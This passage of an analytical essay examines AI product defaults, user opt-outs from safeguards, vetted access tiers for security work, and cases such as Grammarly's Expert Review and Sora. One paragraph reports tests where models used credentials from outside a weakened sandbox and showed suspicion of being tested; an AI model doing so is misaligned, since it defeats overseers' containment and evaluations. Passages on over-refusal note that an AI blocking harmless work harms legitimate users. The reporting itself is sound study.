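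On Anderson and Pildes's account, a company wouldn't have a complete defense in saying that it only gave customers what they wanted. They write that legislators who deny Black citizens the vote express contempt for them, even if the legislators feel none and are merely pandering to white constituents. Disenfranchisement is much worse than a choice of voice. Their definition also fits Samira's checkbox better than it fits Siri, because the headshot tool treats Samira differently from other customers, whereas Siri spoke to men and women in the same voice. UNESCO objects to how the default represents women to everybody.

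In April 2021, Apple announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and that users would pick one when they first set up a device (Apple, 2021). The change also removed the male default used in some countries, according to TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice*. People who had already set up their phones presumably kept the voice they had. Apple attributed the change to its commitment to diversity and didn't mention UNESCO, so it isn't clear how much the criticism influenced the decision.

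### What the evidence on voices shows

A machine's apparent gender affects how people treat it. In *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri had 402 participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labeled human or AI and given different genders. Participants exploited the AI partners labeled female more than the humans labeled female. In a 2023 experiment described in Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, 18% of users' interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one.

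Companies also have a commercial reason to give products a gender. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (2022) reports that Ashley Martin and Malia Mason searched 9,767 Amazon reviews for signs that customers who gendered a product were more attached to it. They concluded that gendering increases affection for a product and reinforces stereotypes. Reviews alone can't show whether the gendering or the affection came first, since customers may call a device "she" because they are already fond of it.

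None of this shows that people treat women worse after using a female-voiced assistant. Live Science presents that only as a worry. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) calls researchers' conclusions about gendered voices "polarised", and *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes earlier results as mixed, with some studies finding that people trust voices of their own gender more. A better test would be to randomly assign new phone owners a male-voiced or female-voiced assistant and compare how the two groups treat women some months later.

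These studies also concern the voice itself, not the default. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people setting up a phone keep a preselected female voice. If the company instead makes them choose and 600 pick the female voice, only 350 fewer people will give orders to it, and any harm that comes from hearing an obedient woman would fall by about 37%. But if the harm comes from the company presenting a woman's voice as the natural one for an assistant, requiring a choice removes nearly all of it. The change may therefore satisfy critics who object to what the default expresses but disappoint those who worry about users' behavior.

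### Is it just offense?

A skeptic might say that "expressive harm" is a dignified name for offense. People take offense at many things, and a company that changed its defaults whenever someone was offended would never stop changing them.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Waldron (2012) accepts that offense alone doesn't justify legal restriction. A newspaper cartoon of a religious leader as a terrorist may offend believers, but he distinguishes it from a libelous attack on a group's dignity and would not restrict it by law.

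Anderson and Pildes also look beyond hurt feelings to an act's public meaning, which depends on how the act fits with a community's other practices and its history. They describe a white man who arrives at a hotel and hands his car keys to a Black man in a business suit, assuming he is a valet. This insults the Black man, even though the white man sincerely meant no offense. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), however, Black residents testified that a traffic barrier around a white neighborhood humiliated them, and the Supreme Court upheld the barrier. Anderson and Pildes don't say whether the Court was right about the facts, but they agree that such testimony can't by itself settle what an act means.

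General opinion doesn't decide it either. In the United States, men once routinely complimented women at work on their looks, and most people saw nothing wrong with it. Anderson and Pildes think the habit was insulting even then, because men didn't treat one another that way and it fit a long history of keeping women out of serious jobs.

We can apply this test to the headshot tool without asking how upset Samira is. If the tool keeps nuns' habits and turbans but removes hijabs, the default is hard to explain without some view about hijabs. If it removes all headwear, including baseball caps, the company may just have wanted clear pictures of faces. The company would still have overlooked the difference between a hijab and a baseball cap, but that is a milder fault.

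The legal scholar Matthew Adler raised two deeper doubts, about what it means for an action to express an attitude and about whether a group such as a legislature can have attitudes at all. Anderson and Pildes answered that groups, including companies, adopt procedures for deciding what they jointly intend. In his reply, Adler agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue", because he had been criticizing theories about the linguistic meaning of laws, which Anderson and Pildes weren't defending.

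A more practical difficulty is that people can interpret the same default in opposite ways. Before 2021, Siri was male by default in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Some commentators guessed that users there wanted a more authoritative assistant. In its report, UNESCO pointed out that those users tend to come from countries where wealthy families once employed men and boys as servants. If a male voice can suggest either authority or service, we can't infer much about a company's attitude from the voice alone. The test of public meaning rules out far-fetched interpretations, but it may leave two reasonable ones, which weakens the complaint.

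### No default is neutral

Another objection is that every default expresses something, so avoiding expressive harm is hopeless. For example, listeners tended to hear Quinn, a Siri voice that Apple designed to be gender-neutral, as female, and did so more when they also saw a woman's portrait (*New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender*, 2025). In the systematic review, listeners often heard other "genderless" voices as male or female too.

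This does show that Samira needs a better complaint than "the default expresses something". She has to explain why it is disrespectful and suggest a less disrespectful alternative, which often exists. The license-plate fuel rule isn't neutral either, since it favors people whose plates match the day they run out of gas, but nobody would find it insulting. Similarly, a company could choose each new user's voice at random, as the systematic review mentions. About half of users would still start with a female voice, but the company would no longer be treating it as the obvious one for an assistant.

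### Changing the default and keeping the option

Samira wants the company to tick the box for everyone. This would change the setting other people start with but leave them free to choose something else, so it is neither an opt-out nor a veto. Suppose ten other customers wear a hijab and would like a picture without it. Each would have to spend two seconds unticking the box, but they would lose the option altogether if the company banned the removal of head coverings.

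A group can therefore ask for a new default on weaker grounds than it would need for a ban. UNESCO couldn't show that female-voiced assistants harm women, so it would have had a poor case for abolishing a voice that many people like. But changing the default only adds one step for some users, so a plausible argument about what the default expresses may be enough to justify the change.

There are at least three ways to do it:

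| Method | What a user who does nothing gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the default | The new default | People who liked the old one have to switch back |
| Ask each user | Nothing until she answers | Every question takes time |
| Vary the default by place | The local default | Local minorities may get the one they object to |

Changing the default works best when one option respects everybody, as with Samira's checkbox. It works less well for voices. If Apple had made Siri male everywhere, women could have complained that the company considered men more competent, and the change would not have settled the dispute.

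Asking users to choose avoids that problem, since the company doesn't have to prefer either answer. Johnson and Goldstein (2004) discuss the benefits and drawbacks of this approach, called mandated choice, for organ donation. It is practical for only a few settings. At ten seconds each, 60 questions would take ten minutes, and people would probably start picking the first option. A company can also express an attitude through how it asks. Samsung once labeled the female voice of its assistant Bixby "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male voice "assertive" and "confident", although users were free to pick either, and later removed the labels.

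Anderson and Pildes's theory gives some support to varying the default by place, since public meaning depends on a community's history and practices. A form of address that is polite in one country may be rude in another. But a company that follows local custom may endorse the custom that a minority objects to. If it ticked Samira's box in Indonesia and left it unticked in France, Samira would have even more reason to object in Paris, because the company would evidently know how to respect her and have decided not to.

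Some defaults are unavoidable, whatever users think of them. A chatbot can't ask about someone's politics before each answer, and many people wouldn't want to tell it. The neutrality instruction that Westwood and his coauthors used is a new default for such cases, and users can still ask for a one-sided argument.

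## Who bears the cost when a user switches off a safeguard?

Samira's checkbox changes only her own pictures and puts nobody at risk, but other settings are riskier. A safeguard is a restriction that a company builds into an AI system to prevent harm to its user or to others. An adult who switches one off may be accepting a risk to herself or imposing one on strangers.

### Whom a safeguard protects

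Companies often describe all their safeguards together as "safety", but they protect different people:

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | Who bears the cost if a user switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break from a long chat | The user | The user |
| A refusal to undress people in photographs, as Grok did | The people in the photographs | Those people |
| A refusal to help break into computer networks | The networks' owners and customers | The owners and customers |
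| A refusal to help a drunk user plan his drive home | The user and everyone else on the road | All of them |

Consent can justify switching off the reminders, because people can give up their own claims. If Leo turns them off and chats until four in the morning, he is the one who is tired at work. But only Paula can give up her claim that nobody should undress her in a photograph. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrict an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. He excluded children because he thought others must protect them even from their own actions.

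In the external-effect formula, a safeguard that protects only the user affects vᵢ, while one that protects other people reduces their h terms. When a safeguard protects both, the user can consent only to the risk to herself. The drunk driver can accept the danger to himself, but the company still has to refuse because he would also endanger pedestrians.

Even a safeguard of the first kind shouldn't always have a simple switch. Suppose Leo turns off the messages that suggest a crisis line while he is in good spirits. Three months later he is desperate, and the setting still applies, though he probably wouldn't have chosen it for that situation. A company could make the choice expire after a month or take effect only after a day's delay. Either rule would still let Leo refuse the messages, but would make it harder to do so on a whim.

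Under bounded personalization, safeguards that protect other people should be among the limits that no user can change. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool that detects images of such abuse. The children it protects aren't party to the chat, so it would make no sense to let the user opt out.

### How much harm can one person do?

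Companies could object that almost nobody who turns off a safeguard will hurt anyone. We can estimate the harm as

expected harm = N × p × q × H,

where N is the number of users, p is the share who opt out, q is the share of those who misuse the system, and H is the harm that each misuser does. With a million users, 1% opting out and 1 in 10,000 of those misusing the system,

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 person.

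The expected harm is therefore H, the harm done by the one user in 10,000 who misuses the system. If that person uses it to write a few nasty messages, the company can probably tolerate that. If he shuts down a hospital's computers, the good behavior of the other 9,999 users doesn't offset the harm.

Suppose each of those 9,999 gains $20 from the setting, about $200,000 in total. (All dollar figures here are invented.) The setting is worthwhile only if the misuser does less than $200,000 of damage. A smaller company would get the same answer, because N and p affect the gains and the harm equally. The comparison depends on how much each honest user gains, how common misusers are among those who opt out, and how much damage each can do.

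The company couldn't learn much from a trial period without misuse. If each of the 10,000 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the system, the chance that none of them does is about 37%. Even a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce no misuse about 5% of the time.

### The people most eager to opt out

Misusers are more likely than other users to opt out, which the calculation so far does not account for. Someone who intends to misuse the system has the most reason to switch off a safeguard that stops him, while most honest users never run into it.

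Suppose 100 of the million users intend misuse. If they opt out at the same 1% rate as everyone else, only one of them opts out, as before. If 90% of them opt out, there are 90 misusers without the safeguard, and the expected harm is 90 times as large.

The company might try to discourage opt-outs with a tedious form. That could make the mix worse, because idle honest users give up sooner than people with a plan. Suppose the form halves the number of honest users who opt out, but the share of misusers who do so falls only from 90% to 80%:

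| Who opts out | Honest users | Misusers | Damage per misuser above which the setting isn't worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of everyone | 9,999 | 1 | About $200,000 |
| 1% of honest users, 90% of misusers | 9,999 | 90 | About $2,200 |
| 0.5% of honest users, 80% of misusers, after a tedious form | About 5,000 | 80 | About $1,250 |

For the last row, we assume that honest users who complete the form still gain $20 each after accounting for the effort. The form prevents some harm but halves honest users' gains, so the setting becomes even harder to justify.

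### Where the vaccine comparison fails

Vaccine exemptions raise a similar problem, because an unvaccinated person may infect others. Suppose a measles vaccine works perfectly and each patient would infect 15 people if nobody were immune. When 95% of people are vaccinated, each patient infects an average of 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 others, and an outbreak dies out after about four cases. At 90%, each patient infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows. The threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. A society can therefore allow some exemptions with little risk to others, but a few more may let an epidemic start.

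Misuse doesn't spread from one user to the next as measles does, so no level of coverage makes it die out, and a company can't justify opt-outs merely by showing that most users keep the safeguard. In the first calculation, 99% of users kept it, and the other 1% still included someone who misused the system. The expected harm rises in proportion to the number of misusers, starting with the first.

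People who avoid vaccines rarely want to infect anyone, while some people who switch off safeguards want to cause harm. A person who is worried about measles can also protect herself by getting vaccinated, but Paula gains no protection from keeping the safeguard on in her own photo editor.

The comparison with vaccination works better for harms that depend on how many people contribute to them. A few convincing fakes may leave people's trust in photographs intact, but if half the pictures online are fake, people may stop believing the real ones too. Medical exemptions are also a useful precedent. A doctor has to confirm that the patient qualifies, and AI companies have similarly begun to check people who ask for fewer restrictions.

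### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from around December. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he presented this as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on films. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that he still ruled out content that harms others, so he was offering adults control only over restrictions that protected them from themselves.

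The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out of the mode. He also wasn't sure it would be harmless for young adults, since nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots could be. Both are better reasons to refuse the mode than moral disapproval of other people's private chats, which would be a poor one.

Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI announced that it had formed a council of eight wellbeing experts, who could give advice but had no veto. In January 2026 it briefed them on the plan, and they unanimously opposed it. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One of them, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which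 draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the company had already told the council it would go ahead.

The warnings about OpenAI's adult mode concern both adults and minors. An informed adult can accept some risk of becoming dependent on the chatbot, although her attachment may impair the judgment she would need to stop using it. A minor can't consent to that risk, so OpenAI had to know which users were adults before it could treat adult mode as a personal choice.

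OpenAI planned to rely on software that predicts a user's age to keep minors out of ChatGPT's adult mode. *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (Engadget) reports that this software at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million minors reportedly used ChatGPT each week. If the software had checked them all and made errors at that rate, it would have classed 12 million as adults. If 1% of those had looked for erotica, that would be 120,000 minors a week. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) gives an error rate of about 10% among users in general, which may be a different measure.

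OpenAI could have made the software stricter, but it would then have mistaken more adults for minors. Among 1,000 hypothetical users, 100 of them minors, a lenient setting might miss 12 minors and misclassify 18 adults, while a strict one might miss three minors and misclassify 135 adults. Those adults would have to prove their age or go without Adult Mode. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes that some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT treated them as teenagers.

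OpenAI also had trouble removing one safeguard without weakening others. Its engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content. The Next Web reports that when they used data that included such content, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and that this material was hard to filter out. An adult can agree to read erotica, but her agreement doesn't protect anyone else if the same training makes the model worse at refusing requests for sexual stories about children.

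In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, which it had already moved from December to the first quarter. A spokesperson said that other work had priority and that "we still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults". On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. Some employees doubted that it served the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided.

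By September, OpenAI still had no launch date for adult content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The following month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of OpenAI's age prediction. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send 982 prompts that suggested a teenage user, some of which said outright that the user was 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that ChatGPT acknowledged these ages in its replies but didn't switch the accounts to its teen mode. The prompts weren't 982 independent tests, and the software also considers an account's age and pattern of use, which a week of testing may not imitate well. But if a child can tell ChatGPT her age without triggering teen mode, OpenAI isn't ready to rely on age prediction to keep children from accessing erotica.

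The objections about minors would be weaker if OpenAI required proof of age from everyone who wanted the mode. But OpenAI would then have to persuade adults to hand over their documents, and it would still have to address the experts' concern about dependence.

### Fewer restrictions for people the company has checked

Age is a crude test, but it can be enough for a book or film. It's no help with a capability that is dangerous in the hands of some adults and useful to others. A security engineer may need to show that a flaw in a hospital's network would let an intruder in, and an intruder may want the same information to break in.

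In September 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by releasing one model under two names. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs, and each program relaxes only the restrictions relevant to that work. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

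In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its tiered program for people who protect computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the Blue tier removes an outer layer of screening that checks requests before the model carries them out, but the model itself still refuses many of the riskiest requests. The Red tier gives access to models that OpenAI trained to do security work and refuse less. On a set of advanced requests, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, or 2.0% for Blue users, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. By this measure, OpenAI accepts much more risk from a Red user than from a Blue one.

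OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "critical" for hacking ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version does defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses. A small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got the full features. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

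Vetting directly addresses the selection effect. Suppose a company checks the 9,999 honest users and 90 misusers from the earlier example, and turns away 95% of the misusers and, by mistake, 20% of the honest users. That leaves about 8,000 honest users and an average of 4.5 misusers. The setting is then worthwhile if each misuser does less than about $35,600 of damage, compared with $2,200 without the check. If each could do $1 million, the expected damage would be $4.5 million and the honest users' gain only $160,000, so even a check this good wouldn't be enough on its own.

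Companies keep monitoring users after approving them. OpenAI monitors Daybreak users, restricts what they may use the models for and requires legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make it harder for someone else to take over a trusted account.

An honest user with a secure account can still cause harm if the AI system goes beyond her instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misalignment" as well as misuse. Anthropic tested this by giving models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of cases and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug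 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also expressed more suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behavior in ordinary use harder to predict.

It also matters who decides which people to trust. OpenAI declined to name Astra's testers. The safety framework behind its release decisions covers how capable a model is, not who may use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to organizations in the United States. A hospital in Nairobi needs protection from hackers as much as one in Boston does. Both could use Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in their software, but under those terms only the Boston hospital could hope to get Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits on testing whether an intruder could exploit those weaknesses.

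### What honest users pay

Everyone else is still subject to the safeguards, even when they block harmless work. Many professional cyber defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

A fairly accurate filter can still block many harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the filter catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the rest, or 9,999 requests. About 99% of the requests it blocks are then harmless. If each mistake costs a user $1, the filter is worthwhile only if the harmful requests it catches would have caused more than about $101 of damage each, on average. It could easily meet that threshold if it stops serious attacks, but not if it mostly stops rude jokes.

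Companies can reduce this burden without letting users switch anything off. When Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers instead, so the user usually still gets an answer, though it may be weaker. Anthropic said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 than from the earlier ones on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let everyone use Fable to find software flaws, though not to exploit them. Help Net Security reports a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. If both figures applied to the same work, 100 interruptions on Fable 5 would have fallen to about 16 on Fable 5.2.

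Fewer interruptions are good for honest users only if the safeguards still stop dishonest ones. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, and it commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Users can count how often they are blocked, but they can't check what the safeguards miss.

Vetting also reduces people's privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company is developing a system that would run the checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would suit a bank with a large computing department better than a researcher who works alone.

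For something like adult mode, identity checks would be more intrusive. A leak could connect a woman's name to her most intimate chats, and she might reasonably give up erotica to avoid that risk. A company could protect her better by using an outside service that confirms she is over 18 without revealing her identity to the company, provided the service keeps no record of where she uses her proof of age.

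### Models that anyone can download

All of these arrangements depend on the company that runs the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, people can run copies on their own computers. The developer can't check their identities, see their requests or take the copies back. Anthropic warns of a related problem with distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. That person can then release the new model without adequate safeguards.

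A company's safeguards prevent less harm when people can get a comparable model elsewhere. If a criminal could do $1 million of damage with an unrestricted Fable and $900,000 with a model he can download, Fable's safeguards prevent only the remaining $100,000. They would prevent the full $1 million if nothing comparable were available.

A safeguard may still be worth having even if it only delays misuse. Suppose openly available models catch up within a year. Defenders with early access can use that time to repair their systems, so criminals will have less to attack by the time they get a capable model. OpenAI gives much the same reason for opening Daybreak to defenders before such capabilities spread.

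Delay is less useful with erotica, because there is nothing comparable to repair and smaller companies already sell it. OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode didn't stop a determined 15-year-old from finding an erotic chatbot. But he would have to look for one, whereas he may already have ChatGPT on his phone for homework.

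## What happened when one party's objection changed an AI product for everyone?

OpenAI's wellbeing experts unanimously opposed adult mode, but they could only advise. Some outsiders with no more formal power got quicker results. AI companies changed products for all their users after complaints from a journalist, a civil rights leader's family, a film star and a senator. None of these objectors held a collective veto, so the companies decided what to change, and they often removed more than the objector needed.

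### Grammarly's Expert Review

Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, added a feature called Expert Review for paying customers in August 2025. *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026) describes how it worked. A customer who submitted a text saw a message that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece", then another that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of her career. Short comments under Angwin's name, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by Angwin and a button that inserted an example into the customer's text.

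Angwin, an investigative journalist, had neither written nor approved the advice, which software had generated from experts' published work. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that the other names included Stephen King, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, and some fairly obscure academics. Angwin learned about the advice in March 2026 from an article by the journalist Casey Newton, who had found his own name in the feature.

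Angwin objects that Superhuman sold her name without asking or paying her, and that customers might blame her for bad advice. A student who followed it and got a poor grade could think less of her. Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* also quotes her as saying the edits "were making the sentences worse". No setting in her own copy of Grammarly could have helped, because the comments appeared on other people's screens.

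Superhuman first set up an email address for writers who wanted to opt out, in effect offering subject-level blocks. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) points out that this couldn't help dead writers, or living ones who didn't know Grammarly was using their names. Suppose the feature used the names of 500 experts, of whom 100 were dead, and 40% of the living found out. If half of those opted out, Superhuman would remove 400 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 names and keep 420.

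Superhuman disabled Expert Review for everyone a day after creating the email address, according to The Verge's report, which beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* quotes. Angwin filed her proposed class action that same day, March 11. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the company had announced its decision before she filed, according to Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly ‘Misappropriated’ Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit*. Futurism's *Grammarly Forgot to Mention Something in Its Giant Apology* puts the two events at about the same time. The lawsuit therefore probably didn't cause the decision, though Superhuman might well have expected to be sued for using hundreds of names without permission.

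Angwin's suit seeks a smaller change to the product than Superhuman had already made. She wants a court to forbid using people's names without their consent and to award compensation. Superhuman could have met the first demand by getting the experts' consent, or by giving the same advice without names.

Its customers don't seem to have lost much. Newton had found the comments generic, and Mehrotra told Gizmodo that the feature had "very little usage". He had a reason to play down its usage, because Angwin is also claiming the profits, which she believes ran to millions of dollars. But he later conceded on a podcast that it "was not a good feature" (TechRadar, *‘The feature was not a good feature’*).

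Superhuman withdrew Expert Review but said it was redesigning the feature so that experts could choose to take part and control how the feature represented them. It also called Angwin's legal claims "without merit" and promised to fight them.

### Who could appear in a Sora video

OpenAI launched its video app Sora on September 30, 2025, with different rules for different subjects, and within three weeks it had changed or tightened all of them:

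| Subject of the video | Rule at launch | Change in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | OpenAI promised owners an opt-in and said it would block well-known characters |
| Dead public figures | Allowed | OpenAI blocked Martin Luther King Jr. and let other estates ask for the same |
| Living people | Allowed only with their permission | OpenAI kept the rule and promised to enforce it better |

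Opting characters out of Sora 2 was laborious, and meanwhile users were making videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi. OpenAI wouldn't accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works, according to *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025). A studio with 5,000 characters that spent ten minutes on each request would need more than 800 hours.

Within days, Sam Altman promised in *Sora update #1* that owners would get controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and could decide how users may depict their characters, "including not at all". He said he was taking feedback from users and rights holders. The Motion Picture Association, whose members include Disney and Netflix, must have issued its statement after this promise, because the statement, quoted in IBC (2025), refers to it. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore*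 nevertheless presents the promise as a response to the association. The statement may still have affected what OpenAI did next. NPR (2025) reported that by October 20, OpenAI had said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and remove existing videos that broke the rules.

Some users were furious. One wrote that playing with copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun". Users lost harmless tributes as well as the Nazi SpongeBob, because an opt-in rule blocks a character even if its owner wouldn't mind or can't be found. But owners can still give permission later, as Disney did when it agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

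OpenAI changed its rule for dead people in two steps. Users had made videos of King stealing from a grocery store and, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports, making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him, and on October 7 King's daughter Bernice wrote on X that she agreed. OpenAI then let estates request a block for people who were "recently deceased". It didn't define the term, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, so it was unclear whether the rule covered Robin Williams, who had been dead for 11 years, or King, who had been dead for 57.

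On October 16, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate issued a joint statement, which The Root reproduces. OpenAI had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Other estates could also request blocks, and this option was no longer limited to people who had died recently. The statement acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but gave families the final say.

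Bernice King replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). She did not say this of all the videos, and the block also stopped a teacher from making a respectful video of King for a history lesson. OpenAI could have tried to block only degrading videos, but its software would have had to distinguish mockery of King from satire that uses him to make a point about someone else. People disagree about such cases, so a filter would have made mistakes.

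The block covered only King. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a law journal article, notes that other famous historical figures remained available. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, had also protested videos in which her father made crude jokes (PC Gamer). In *Forgiveness Before Permission*, Rosenberg objects that OpenAI left families to search the internet for abuses and then ask for help.

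Sora wasn't supposed to depict living people without their consent, but users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston anyway. He went to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 OpenAI promised the union and the main talent agencies that it would strengthen its safeguards. The union says OpenAI also apologized (TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*). Cranston's case was different because he needed OpenAI only to enforce a rule it already had. If it did so accurately, other users would lose nothing that the rules had allowed. They could still make videos of people who had agreed to appear, such as the boxer Jake Paul, an investor in OpenAI.

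### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, saying it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on other work. AP (2026) also recalled the complaints about deepfakes in its report, which could lead readers to conclude that the objectors had won, but OpenAI did not give those complaints as its reason.

The costs make this plausible. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. That is about $5.5 billion a year. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Disney deal ended along with the app, before any money changed hands.

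MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) suggests that the new restrictions reduced interest in Sora. If so, the objections may have contributed indirectly to the shutdown. But apps that become popular overnight often lose users once the novelty wears off, and the download figures can't separate the two causes. OpenAI also didn't act as if it was giving in to its critics. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026) reports that the company published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards one day before announcing the shutdown. Field also quotes Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, complaining that companies seem to change things only for business reasons.

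OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the end date for the app and September 24 for the version that software developers used. Shutting down Sora did not remove King videos that people had already copied to other sites.

### Five shorter cases

In June 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Google apologized and removed the label. In 2018, WIRED tested the app with tens of thousands of animal pictures. It could find pandas and poodles, but it returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The New York Times found in 2023 that searches for gorillas still returned nothing, and Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels didn't outweigh the risk of harm.

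Alciné had good reason to want a change for everyone, because if he had only switched off labels for himself, the app could have applied the same insulting label to the next Black user. But the change left people who photograph gorillas unable to search for those pictures.

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down a request from OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to voice the system, and her lawyers wrote to the company to ask how it had made Sky. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to a different actress and wasn't an imitation. The Washington Post later reviewed records that supported OpenAI's account of the hiring. Users lost one of five voices, and the actress who had recorded Sky had her work withdrawn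 because she sounded like a more famous actress.

In February 2024, users of X found that Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers when they asked for German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. In a post the next day, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. For six months, users couldn't generate pictures of people with Gemini even for unrelated purposes, such as a picture of a nurse for a clinic's leaflet. Google began to restore the function in late August, starting with paying subscribers.

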